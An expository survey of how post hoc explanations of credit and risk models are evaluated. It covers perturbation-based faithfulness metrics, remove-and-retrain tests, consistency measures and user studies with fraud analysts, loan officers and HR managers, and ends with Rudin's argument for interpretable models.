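Real credit models and court risk scores have no known correct explanations to compare against, but anyone who can run the model can change an input and see how the score changes. Some researchers consider this the proper test of an explanation. If an explainer attributes a credit refusal to recent credit inquiries, changing the inquiries should change the score more than changing the feature it ranked last. If the score hardly changes, the explanation is wrong about the model, even if it sounds plausible.

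The test uses the lender's own model and the people it scores, so there is no need to assume that results from a logistic regression or an invented dataset will carry over. It also works whether or not the model learned what its makers intended. An auditor needs no access to the model's internals, only the ability to submit altered applications. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, add that calling a feature "important" has no clear meaning without a comparison to another input in which that feature differs. Every feature attribution therefore already depends on a what-if case, even if nobody mentions it. Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning*, call testing against the model's behaviour the conventional measure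 of explanation quality.

### What the measures compute

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, divide these tests into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. In the formulas below, f(x) is the model's output for applicant x, usually the probability of the predicted outcome.

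PGI and PGU, the noise-based measures in OpenXAI, have these formulas:

$$\text{PGI}_K(x) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|f(x) - f(x'_{\text{top }K})\big| \qquad \text{PGU}_K(x) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|f(x) - f(x'_{\text{rest}})\big|$$

Here x′ is the applicant with noise added to either the top K features or the rest. The absolute value stops upward and downward changes from cancelling out. Both measures use only the order of the features, not the size of their attributions.

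Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which researchers first used on text, remove features instead of adding noise to them. If R is the set of features that the explanation picks out, then

$$\text{Comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } R) \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x \text{ with only } R)$$

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, meaning that removing the features it lists greatly lowers the model's confidence, and a low sufficiency score, meaning that keeping only those features barely lowers it. Suppose "removing" a feature means setting it to its average, and the explanation for the credit applicant lists inquiries and history. Without them, the predicted probability of default falls from 0.92 to 0.55, a comprehensiveness of 0.37. With only those two, it is 0.90, a sufficiency score of 0.02. The two features with the largest slopes, utilisation and inquiries,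 do worse, with a comprehensiveness of 0.19 and a sufficiency score of 0.11.

Infidelity and faithfulness correlation use the attributions themselves, not just their order. Infidelity treats an attribution φ as a prediction of how much the output will change, and averages the squared error over many random changes I:

$$\text{Infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi \cdot I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

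Faithfulness correlation replaces random sets of features S with reference values, adds up their attributions and checks whether larger totals go with larger changes in output:

$$\text{Faithfulness correlation} = \text{corr}_S\Big(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{S \leftarrow \text{reference}})\Big)$$

The German research centre DFKI lists several variants of this idea in its online catalogue of metrics. They differ in whether they scale each attribution by the size of the change and in whether they use a correlation or a squared error. The choice of variant can reverse which explanation scores better. On the log-odds scale of the credit model, with noise of 0.1 standard deviations on every feature, the slopes have a perfect infidelity of 0 and the contributions score 0.031. The contributions are correct, yet they score worse than an explanation that gives every feature zero, which scores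 0.019. Faithfulness correlation, with the average applicant as the reference and one feature replaced at a time, gives the contributions a perfect 1 and the slopes −0.44.

Tests that change one feature at a time can also miss interactions between features. Suppose a model refuses anyone with either a bankruptcy or a recent default, and an applicant has both. Removing only one doesn't change the refusal, so each seems unimportant. Quantus' *User guidelines* warn that most perturbation metrics don't account for such interactions. PGI partly accounts for this one, because at K = 2 it changes both features together.

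### Noise favours slopes and mean replacement favours contributions

The credit applicant's features can be ranked by slope (utilisation, inquiries, history) or by contribution (inquiries, history, utilisation). The table shows how much the probability of default changes when the top features in each ranking are set to their averages (upper half) or have noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 added to them (lower half).

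| Kind of change and ranking | Top feature | Top two | All three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean replacement, ranked by slope | 0.017 | 0.186 | 0.417 | 0.206 |
| Mean replacement, ranked by contribution | 0.148 | 0.367 | 0.417 | 0.311 |
| Random noise, ranked by slope | 0.0061 | 0.0078 | 0.0084 | 0.0074 |
| Random noise, ranked by contribution | 0.0049 | 0.0057 | 0.0084 | 0.0063 |

Mean replacement moves inquiries by 1.5 standard deviations and utilisation by 0.2, because this applicant's utilisation is already close to average. Noise moves every feature by the same typical amount, so the feature with the steepest slope changes the score most. For a logistic regression, this holds for every applicant. If the features are continuous and all get the same amount of Gaussian noise, ranking them by size of slope gives the highest possible expected PGI.

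According to the OpenXAI appendix, Agarwal and colleagues scale each feature to between 0 and 1 before adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. They flip yes-or-no features with a probability of about 8%, which gives the same average amount of change. The appendix also lists milder defaults for the perturbation code (0.05 for the noise and 3% for the flips), so anyone repeating the benchmark has to check which values are in use.

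The published results follow this pattern. On HELOC, where every feature is continuous, the logistic regression's PGI is 0.076 for OpenXAI's four slope methods (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, LIME and Integrated Gradients). The two contribution methods, Gradient x Input and SHAP, score 0.046 and 0.045, not far above the random control at 0.039. On Adult, the slope methods score 0.124 to 0.126, the contribution methods 0.062 and the control 0.043. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME are the most faithful to the model. For the logistic regressions, it is safer to conclude only that these methods return the quantity measured by adding small, equal noise.

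The amount of noise also affects which features rank highest. In *Accurate Estimation of Feature Importance Faithfulness for Tree Models*, Gajewski, Karczmarz and colleagues (2024) studied a version of PGI that squares the change in output, which gives large changes more weight. Their method computes it exactly for models made of decision trees, instead of estimating it from random draws. They also built rankings to score well on it, by picking the feature whose noise changes the output most, then the feature that adds most to the first, and so on. In the larger of their two models of house prices, this ranking had the same top feature as SHAP in 19% of cases with noise of 0.1 standard deviations, 30% with 0.3 and 57% with 1.0.

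Changing the amount of noise can also change which method gets the higher PGI. On a wine-quality model, Gajewski and colleagues found that a ranking built for noise of 0.1 beat SHAP when both were tested with that amount (0.024 against 0.013), but lost when the noise was raised to 1.0 (0.192 against 0.221). Small noise tests the model's behaviour close to the applicant, while larger noise reaches inputs further away, where the model may behave differently. A published PGI is therefore not fully defined unless the benchmark also reports the amount of noise.

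Random draws also add some error. With 100 draws, the number OpenXAI uses, the average error was between 12% and 16% on Gajewski and colleagues' single-tree models of wine quality and house prices. Averaging over a thousand applicants removes most of that error, but the score for one applicant's explanation remains imprecise.

### Impossible applicants

The main objection to these tests is that the altered rows can be unrealistic. Suppose a 22-year-old with two years of credit history applies for a loan, and a benchmark replaces the two years with the average, which is 15 years. The new row describes someone who first borrowed at the age of seven. The training data contained nobody like that, so the model's score for the row depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

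Noise can cause the same problem. If recorded incomes run from 0 to $1 million, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the scaled feature has a standard deviation of $100,000 in income. More than a third of the noisy copies of someone who earns $30,000 will then have a negative income, unless the software cuts off the values. Benchmarks often split a category such as housing into separate yes-or-no columns, and flipping these one by one can produce an applicant who both owns and rents the same home.

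Critics usually object that one can't tell whether the output changed because information was missing or because the row was strange. Hase and colleagues find this objection too weak, because for a given trained model it is clear that replacing the features changed the output. They argue instead from what people take an explanation to mean. Someone who reads that credit history was important expects to learn how the training data led the model to treat that history as evidence. On rows unlike any in the training data, the output depends heavily on the random starting weights and the designer's settings. Two networks could treat all real applicants alike and still disagree about the 22-year-old with 15 years of credit. The same explanation would then get different scores on the two networks, for reasons unrelated to real applicants.

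How much impossible applicants distort the test depends on the model. A logistic regression applies the same formula to possible and impossible applicants, so testing it on altered rows still recovers its coefficients correctly. A neural network can behave very differently where it had no training data. Smaller changes keep most rows realistic, but the test then measures something close to a slope. Testing contributions requires larger changes, which are more likely to produce impossible applicants.

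### Using realistic values

One way to make the altered inputs more realistic is to replace a removed feature with values that real applicants have. In one of their tests, Gajewski and colleagues draw each removed feature at random from the test data and average over 100 draws. This avoids negative incomes, but because they draw each feature separately, a 22-year-old can still receive a pensioner's credit history.

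A stricter version would draw the history only from other 22-year-olds. This would make the rows plausible, but the test would no longer isolate what the model uses. If age almost determines the length of the history, the new values will be close to the old one, so the score will barely change even if the model relies on history and ignores age. An explanation that correctly identifies history would then get little credit.

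Hase and colleagues compared several ways of removing words from text and found that some produce stranger inputs than others. Training the model to handle incomplete inputs worked much better. They doubled every training batch by adding a copy of each input with most of its words removed, and accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average across six text datasets. A lender could do the same with partly blank applications, but an auditor can't, because retraining the model already in use would produce a different one.

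Once the inputs are acceptable, there is also less need for an explainer. If the best explanation is the one with the best sufficiency score, a computer can search for it directly. Hase and colleagues gave LIME, Integrated Gradients and several search methods the same computing budget, and only their own local search consistently beat trying random sets of words. It beat the next best method by up to 17 points on comprehensiveness. Popular explainers were therefore far from the best possible score on a measure researchers often use to recommend them.

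### Removing features and retraining

The best-known reply to the objection is to retrain the model on the altered data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call their test ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

1. Run the explainer on the training and test data and rank the features.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of features, for example 10%, with an uninformative value such as the mean, in both sets.
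3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered data and measure its accuracy.
4. Repeat with larger shares. The faster accuracy falls, the better the ranking.

The new model's training data includes many rows with missing features, so such rows are no longer unlike the data it was trained on. On artificial data, accuracy fell only when the test began to remove informative features, as it should. Hooker and colleagues trained five models for each explainer and each share of features removed, to average out random variation between training runs. On several large image datasets, many popular explainers did no better than a random ranking.

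Retraining solves one problem, but it means that ROAR measures the accuracy of a new model rather than the lender's. Suppose the lender's model relies on marital status, while the data also records whether someone is a husband or wife. An explanation that names marital status is correct, but a model retrained without that feature can use the other one and be just as accurate. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that when features are redundant, accuracy may not fall until the test has removed all of them. ROAR therefore shows how much unique information the removed features carried, which is related to what the original model used but isn't the same.

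The altered data can also contain new clues. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained image model can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. In credit data, if an explainer usually ranked history first for applicants who later default and utilisation first for those who repay, the retrained model could predict default from which column had been blanked out. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found a persistent bias towards blurry explanations in image tests.

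Removing the same columns for everyone avoids the clue about positions, but it also means the test no longer evaluates local explanations. In the credit model, if the three features have similar distributions, slopes and contributions both rank utilisation first, inquiries second and history last when averaged over all applicants. They would therefore get identical ROAR scores, although they rank this applicant's features differently.

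Katakam used this version to compare AGOP-IxG with four other explainers on Adult and on a dataset of 30,000 credit card customers. For each explainer, Katakam averaged the attributions over the training set, replaced the top 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% of features with their means, and retrained a neural network each time. The score is the area under the curve (AUC) of accuracy against the share of features removed, and a lower score is better.

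| Explainer | Adult | Credit card default |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.3940 | 0.3813 |
| Gradient x Input | 0.3942 | 0.3834 |
| LIME | 0.3951 | 0.3743 |
| SHAP | 0.3974 | 0.3755 |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.4005 | 0.3787 |

On Adult, the best and worst scores differ by 0.0065, or about 1.7%. On the credit card data, they differ by 0.0091, or about 2.4%. Katakam concludes that all five explainers find comparably important features. That may be true, but the scores would also be this close if the test were insensitive to the quality of the rankings. The comparison includes no random ranking, so it doesn't show whether any of the five did better than chance.

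The percentages also understate the differences between the explainers. If removing features had not reduced accuracy, the area on Adult would have been about 0.4075, half of the original accuracy of 81.5%. Integrated Gradients lowered it by 0.0135 and AGOP-IxG by 0.0070, about half as much. But the explainers rank differently on the two datasets. Gradient x Input is second on Adult and last on the credit card data, while LIME rises from third to first. Four repetitions and two datasets are too few to show that any explainer is better in general.

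Accuracy had little room to fall on either dataset. About three quarters of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so a model can be right about 75% of the time without using any features. In the credit card data, about 78% of customers did not default, so predicting "no default" for everyone would beat the original network's 77.4% accuracy. On Adult, accuracy rose slightly, to about 82%, after four of the five explainers had their top 5% to 10% of features removed. Katakam attributes this to correlated features that could replace the removed ones. ROAR has little power to distinguish explainers on data like these, so a close result is weak evidence that they are equally good.

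Retraining can test local explanations, but it takes more computation. Gajewski and colleagues trained a separate model for every possible set of one, two or three missing features, then scored each case with the model that lacked the features ranked highest in that case's explanation. Each model was trained with the same columns missing for everyone, so the position of a missing value carried no information. SHAP identified important features more accurately than the rankings built on noise, although it had scored worse than them in almost every comparison on the squared PGI. The computation required limits the method to datasets with few features. Theirs had at most 17, while Adult has 104 columns after encoding and would require more than 180,000 models for the sets of three alone.

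### Testing on real applicants only

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, avoid impossible applicants by not altering anyone. Their idea is that people who get the same explanation should also get the same decision. The consistency of the explanation for applicant x is the probability that another applicant with that explanation gets the same decision:

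$$m^c(x) = \Pr\big(f(x') = f(x) \,\big|\, e(x') = e(x)\big)$$

Dasgupta and colleagues also define a measure called sufficiency, which differs from the sufficiency score above. It covers everyone to whom an explanation applies, including people who received a different one. If the model refuses one person for having "more than five inquiries", it should refuse everyone with more than five inquiries. One can check this when the explanation is a rule, but it is unclear when a list of attributions applies to somebody else, so they analyse only consistency for LIME, SHAP and gradients.

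In the credit model, every applicant has the same slopes on the log-odds scale, so an explanation that reports slopes is identical for everyone. If the lender approves 80% of applicants, the probability that two applicants chosen at random get the same decision is only 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. SHAP has perfect consistency because its values add up to the difference between the applicant's score and a fixed average, so two people with the same values must have the same score and get the same decision. Contributions therefore do better than slopes on this test.

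Estimating consistency from a sample of n applicants is simple. For each person, count the others with the same explanation, work out what share of them got the same decision, and average the shares:

$$\widehat{M} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}(N_i > 1)\,\frac{N_i^{\text{same}} - 1}{N_i - 1}$$

Here N is the number of people with that explanation, including the person in question, and N^same is how many of them received the same decision as that person. If 41 people share an explanation and the model refuses 37 of them, each refused applicant scores 36/40 = 0.9 and each approved one scores 3/40 = 0.075. Anyone whose explanation is unique scores 0. Sufficiency uses the same formula, but N counts everyone to whom the explanation applies.

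Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of this estimate is at most

$$\frac{4}{n} + \Big(\sum_{\pi} p(\pi)\, e^{-(n-1)\,q(\pi)}\Big)^2$$

where p(π) is the share of people who receive explanation π and q(π) the share to whom it applies. The first term shrinks as the sample grows. The second comes from explanations too rare to appear twice in the sample. To guarantee a mean squared error of ε, it is enough to have (12/ε) log(3/ε) applicants for each distinct explanation. For an ε of 0.01, a typical error of about 0.1, that is roughly 6,800 applicants per explanation.

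In practice, a far smaller sample can be enough to estimate consistency. Dasgupta and colleagues trained decision trees on the Adult dataset and used each tree's own rules as explanations, so the true consistency was 1. A very small sample gave an accurate estimate when the tree had 64 rules, but with 2,048 rules it took 4,300 people for the estimate to reach 0.9.

Feature attributions are harder to test this way because two people almost never receive identical numbers. For SHAP on Adult, the estimated consistency was 0.02, although the true value is 1. The estimate rose to 0.95 with the coarsest rounding, to 0.68 when only the signs of the values counted, and to 0.15 when only their order did. Dasgupta and colleagues also prove that if every explanation is different, no finite sample can be sure to distinguish an explainer with a consistency of 1 from one with 0.5. This kind of check is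 therefore impossible when a lender gives each applicant a unique list of decimals, but possible when it gives standard reasons such as "too many recent inquiries".

The result also depends on who is in the sample. Dasgupta and colleagues split Adult into two populations with different proportions of high earners. Anchors, an explainer that returns rules, had the highest consistency in one (0.934), and SHAP had the highest in the other (0.885). They advise against using an explainer on a new population without testing it there.

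Tests that use only real applicants can miss faults in an explanation, however. An explainer that attributed every applicant's whole difference from the average score to credit history would have perfect consistency even if the model ignored credit history. A rule based on postcode could have perfect sufficiency because people in that postcode also have low incomes, and the model uses income. To find out whether the postcode itself affects the score, someone still has to change it and run the model again.

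## The view that explanations should be judged by their use

A loan officer uses an explanation to decide whether to overrule the model, and a refused applicant uses it to find out what to change or correct. Some researchers therefore judge an explanation by how well it helps people do such things, and they think a benchmark score means little until the explanation's purpose is stated. For the credit applicant, slopes and contributions gave two rankings, each correct for a different question. Anyone whose benchmark marks one of them as wrong has therefore chosen between two uses, often without saying so.

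### Three kinds of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations by who takes part and what they do:

- In an application-grounded evaluation, real users do their real task, such as deciding on loan applications, and researchers measure how well they do it.
- In a human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task. A common one is forward simulation, in which participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output.
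- In a functionally-grounded evaluation, nobody takes part and a formula stands in for the quality of the explanation. All of OpenXAI's metrics are of this kind.

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider formulas most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model. They also accept them for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical. They leave open which formulas predict success in which applications, and propose finding out with a large table that has real tasks as rows, methods as columns and people's performance in the cells. Researchers could then look for tasks with similar needs, such as those whose users have little time or a lot of expertise. Filling each cell would take an experiment in a real application, which they admit would be expensive.

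They also doubt that formulas can ever be enough to judge an explanation. In their account, people need explanations when they cannot fully specify what they want from a system. For example, a lender may want a fair model without being able to write down everything fairness requires. The same lender probably could not write down everything a good explanation requires either.

### What "faithful" leaves open

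Shanklin and colleagues argue that even an explanation's faithfulness, or how accurately it describes the model, depends on what the reader takes the explanation to mean. They begin with pairs of measures that are rank-non-equivalent, which means that for some model and input, the measures rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders of faithfulness. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation are such a pair, because they rank the credit applicant's slopes and contributions in opposite orders.

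Shanklin and colleagues prove the same for infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, using one invented model with four yes-or-no features. In the case they explain, all four features are "yes" and the score is 20. Switching off one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only the two features with the highest attributions.

| Attributions to the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
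|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one measure. The attributions 12, 3, 2 and 1 match the effect of switching off each feature separately, so their infidelity is 0. But this explanation has the worst sufficiency, because the model's score is only 1 when just the first two features are on. Switching off either of the last two features has a small effect, but switching off both lowers the score by 19.

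To find out where measures like these differ, Shanklin and colleagues write them all in one form, the faithfulness functional:

$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega; s)\big]$$

Here e is the explanation, x the input and s the model's score. The other symbols stand for the three choices behind every such test: ν supplies the comparisons ω, ℓ assigns a value to the model's response, and 𝒜 combines the values. They rewrite eight measures in this form, and each rewritten version ranks every pair of explanations exactly as the original does. Three of them look like this:

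| Measure | Altered inputs | What counts in the explanation's favour | How the results combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | The input after random changes | The attributions closely predict the change in score | Average |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the features that the explanation picks out | The score falls a lot | Only one comparison |
| PGI | The input with noise added to the top-ranked features | The score changes a lot in either direction | Average |

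PGI counts rises and falls in the model's prediction alike, so an explanation of a refusal can score higher for naming a feature that helped the applicant, whereas naming that feature would not raise its comprehensiveness score.

Shanklin and colleagues think the eight measures disagree because they capture different aspects of an explanation's accuracy, much as floor area and number of bedrooms capture different aspects of a house's size. All eight check an explanation against the model's scores, so they share a standard of accuracy, unlike people who disagree about what fairness means. The disagreement also differs from one between two thermometers in the same room, where one is faulty and a better instrument would settle the matter, because none of the eight measures is a rough estimate of another.

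Shanklin and colleagues' other argument doesn't need the functional. Only a definite claim can be checked for accuracy, and a list of attributions isn't one. A reader may take the list as a forecast of how the score would change, a ranking, or a selection of a few features. If the explanation names only inquiries and history, the reader may conclude that the refusal depended on those two features, which comprehensiveness tests, or that they were enough to produce it, which sufficiency tests. Calling the explanation "faithful" doesn't settle which reading is right. Shanklin and colleagues would settle it by looking at the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose, and they apply this approach to the notices that US lenders send to refused applicants.

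Shanklin and colleagues' account of why the eight measures differ is convincing, but part of the agreement they find comes from how they chose the measures. The functional admits only tests that query a fixed model and look at its outputs, so it excludes ROAR, which trains new models. It also cannot represent the idea that a faithful explanation must describe the model's internal computation. Shanklin and colleagues mention that idea and limit their conclusion to the kind of measure they studied. Some disagreements also come from measurement error, such as the random error in PGI, which more draws would reduce.

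### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

A lender could choose a measure by this reasoning and still find that the explanations don't affect anyone's decisions. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations affected the decisions of three professional fraud analysts who review card payments for an online retailer. The retailer's model, a random forest, approves or rejects the clear cases, and the analysts decide the rest. The analysts reviewed 200 transactions with only the transaction data, then 200 with the model's score as well, and finally 300 with each explainer, when they also saw an explanation listing six features. The explainers were LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, a method for models made of decision trees.

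The analysts were right about 62% of the transactions with the data alone, but only 51% with the score. Half the transactions in the sample were fraudulent, so 51% is close to chance. With explanations, accuracy rose to between 56.5% and 59.7%, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant. Of the three explainers, the analysts rated TreeInterpreter most favourably but were least accurate with it.

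Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts and a more realistic design. They kept the actual fraud rate of 15%, let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, and used 500 transactions for each condition. They also added two kinds of worthless explanation, one listing features at random and the other listing irrelevant features, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp.

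The main outcome was the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. Approving a fraudulent purchase counted as a loss of three times its value. Blocking a legitimate one counted as a loss of 0.8 times its value, assuming that half of the blocked customers pay another way and nine in ten stay with the retailer.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per case, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds per case, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
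|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| Data, score and random features | | | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
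| Data, score and irrelevant features | | | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

This time the score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Explanations slowed them down and did not significantly improve accuracy or reduce losses, and the worthless explanations did about as well as the real ones. The analysts still felt more certain with explanations, saying they were sure of their decision in 36% of cases with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone.

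The LIME results also show why the choice of outcome matters. In 2022, LIME had both the highest accuracy and the largest losses, though these were not significantly larger than with the score alone. At a fraud rate of 15%, an analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts were in any condition.

Neither experiment is large enough to rule out a modest benefit. With 500 transactions per condition and accuracy near 82%, chance can easily produce a difference of four percentage points. In 2022 the analysts also saw the explainers one after another, with SHAP first and the worthless explanations last, so they may have learned to ignore explanations over time. Neither team reported how faithful the explanations were on these transactions, and a more faithful explainer might have done better. But the analysts could already see the full record of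 each transaction, and the result for random features suggests that they had little use for a list of six features from any source. In interviews afterwards, they asked for context, such as how the highlighted features related to their own past decisions.

### Loan officers, recruiters and judges

Experiments in lending have had more encouraging results. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicant, and either saw the algorithm's rationale or didn't. It found that the joint decisions were better than those of people or the algorithm alone, and that evaluators were best at overruling the algorithm when its rationale seemed to contradict itself.

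In an interview, Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu says that seeing the rationale hardly changed how often evaluators disagreed with the algorithm, but made their disagreements more likely to be right. Evaluators who saw it turned away fewer qualified borrowers without approving significantly more who later defaulted. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. If this is how explanations help, faithfulness still matters, because a contradiction introduced by the explainer would lead evaluators to correct mistakes the algorithm hadn't made.

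*1 + 1 > 2?* describes another field experiment, with a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators who had either a large amount of information or the machine's explanations, but not both, did not improve on the machine's decisions. Evaluators who had both significantly reduced the default rate. The fraud analysts also had a full record alongside the explanations but gained nothing, so rich information doesn't always make explanations useful. Both lending experiments compare showing a rationale with hiding it, so a lender can't use them to choose between SHAP and LIME.

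In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) showed 410 HR managers in Germany a mock-up of a dashboard that ranks job applicants. Each manager rated it without explanations and then with one of three types: important features, changes that would have altered the ranking, or the general ranking criteria. All three types raised ratings of qualities such as trustworthiness and usefulness, for example from 3.10 to 3.31 for important features. To test their understanding, the managers were also asked to judge five factual statements about what the dashboard showed. The explanations mostly didn't improve their answers.

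The exception was managers with high AI literacy who saw important features. Their average rose from 1.98 to 3.35 correct answers out of five. But that group had started well below the other high-literacy groups, and Kalff and Simbeck suspect a bias, so some of the gain may be a return to a normal score. Among managers with low AI literacy, the average fell from 2.93 to 2.36 when they saw what would have changed the ranking. The experiment tested professionals, but on a simplified task, and doesn't show whether they would have chosen better candidates.

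The evidence on judges concerns risk scores more than explanations of them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on bail, sentencing and parole and concluded that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges often override the scores, and there is little evidence on when this improves their decisions. If a score has little influence on a judge, even a perfect explanation of it can't help much unless the explanation makes the judge take the score more seriously.

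### Whether better scores lead to better decisions

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) reports an experiment in which people classified images with an AI's help. Automatic scores for the explanations correlated poorly with how well the person and the AI did together. On the hard task of telling dog breeds apart, showing people attributions made the two together do worse than the AI alone. These findings may not apply to lending, because people can often recognise a picture whatever the explanation highlights, but a loan officer can't do the same with a row of credit data.

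*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed this problem by using artificial time series that meant nothing to the participants. The researchers also simulated the classifier, so they knew exactly which part of each series it used. Each of 200 participants saw explanations whose highlighted region overlapped that part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the classifier's decision in 20 more rounds.

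Participants' predictions were less accurate when explanations were 70% correct than when they were fully correct, but accuracy fell no further at 55%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants predicted well above chance. Some predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when Baer and colleagues asked what the classifier had used. A large loss of correctness therefore harms understanding, but a small lead on a benchmark may make no difference to users. The experiment doesn't show how small that lead would have to be, because an overlap of 85% can't be converted to a score on a scale such as PGI.

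Asking people whether they like an explanation is a poor substitute for measuring what they do with it. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compares seven automated metrics with people's ratings of explanations that state what change would have altered a decision. Across all the explanations, one metric had a correlation of 0.31 with overall ratings, and the other six had correlations below 0.1 in absolute value. These low correlations are a weakness in the metrics only if the ratings reflect usefulness. The fraud analysts felt more confident with explanations that did not help them. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) reports the opposite error. Participants acted as loan officers on real $10,000 loans, and in a second experiment participants undervalued explanations even when the explanations made their decisions more accurate.

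### Objections and replies

Testing explanations on professionals is expensive, and three analysts are a small basis for a general conclusion, however many transactions they review, because another three might work differently. Researchers can use a formula to compare six explainers on thousands of applicants in an afternoon. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that experiments with people should come first and show which formulas are worth using. But the evidence from Nguyen and colleagues and from Baer and colleagues suggests that nobody has yet found a formula that reliably predicts how much an explanation helps. Cheaper experiments with laypeople have a similar problem. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite research in which people's success at predicting a model's output did not predict whether explanations would help them with a real task.

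Critics also doubt that results carry over from one task to another. The two fraud experiments involved the same analysts and the same retailer, yet the model's score lowered accuracy by 11 points in one and raised it by almost 6 in the other. Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that tests should copy the real task as closely as possible. That is good advice for a company testing its own system, but it weakens the case for ranking explainers by their usefulness in general. If changing the fraud rate and the available choices can reverse a result, a finding about fraud analysts is weak evidence about loan officers.

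The most serious objection is that an explanation can be persuasive or useful without being true. Amarasinghe and colleagues mention an experiment in which explanations led people to trust a biased model. They propose measuring decisions instead of trust and including random explanations as a control. This catches explanations that only reassure people, but it misses those that improve decisions without accurately describing the model. For example, an explainer that ignored the model and pointed to the most worrying facts in each file could improve a loan officer's decisions and so pass an application-grounded test.

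Someone who cares only about the quality of lending decisions might accept that explainer, but a refused applicant has more reason to object. A made-up list of sensible advice could help the applicant get a loan next year, but it would hide the real grounds for the refusal, including any error in the applicant's file. Shanklin and colleagues avoid this difficulty because they never treat usefulness as a replacement for accuracy. In their account, an explanation's purpose determines what it has to be accurate about.

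## The view that benchmarks cannot make post hoc explanations reliable enough

Some critics doubt that any test can make post hoc explanations safe to rely on for serious decisions. Others disagree about how to test an explainer but still expect testing to help.

### Readable models instead of explanations

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that post hoc explanations "must be wrong". An explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the original, so any simpler explanation must differ from the model for some people. If it is wrong for 10% of people and a reader can't tell which ones, the reader has little reason to trust it in any given case.

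An explanation can also reproduce the model's outputs and still name the wrong features. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Both correlate with race in the data, so a rule based on race could reproduce many of the predictions. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, the commercial risk score. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race mattered there, and accused COMPAS of depending on race.

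Rudin would rather use models that people can read from the start. On data from Broward County, Florida, an algorithm called CORELS produced a complete model that predicts an arrest within two years for three groups:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Longer forms are also more likely to contain typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

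COMPAS is a weak baseline, though. Experts designed it without machine learning, and Rudin notes that people could probably understand it if its owner published the formula. The comparison shows that three rules can match a secret formula, not that they can match a neural network. But Rudin also cites studies in which standard machine-learning models predicted reoffending about as accurately as interpretable ones.

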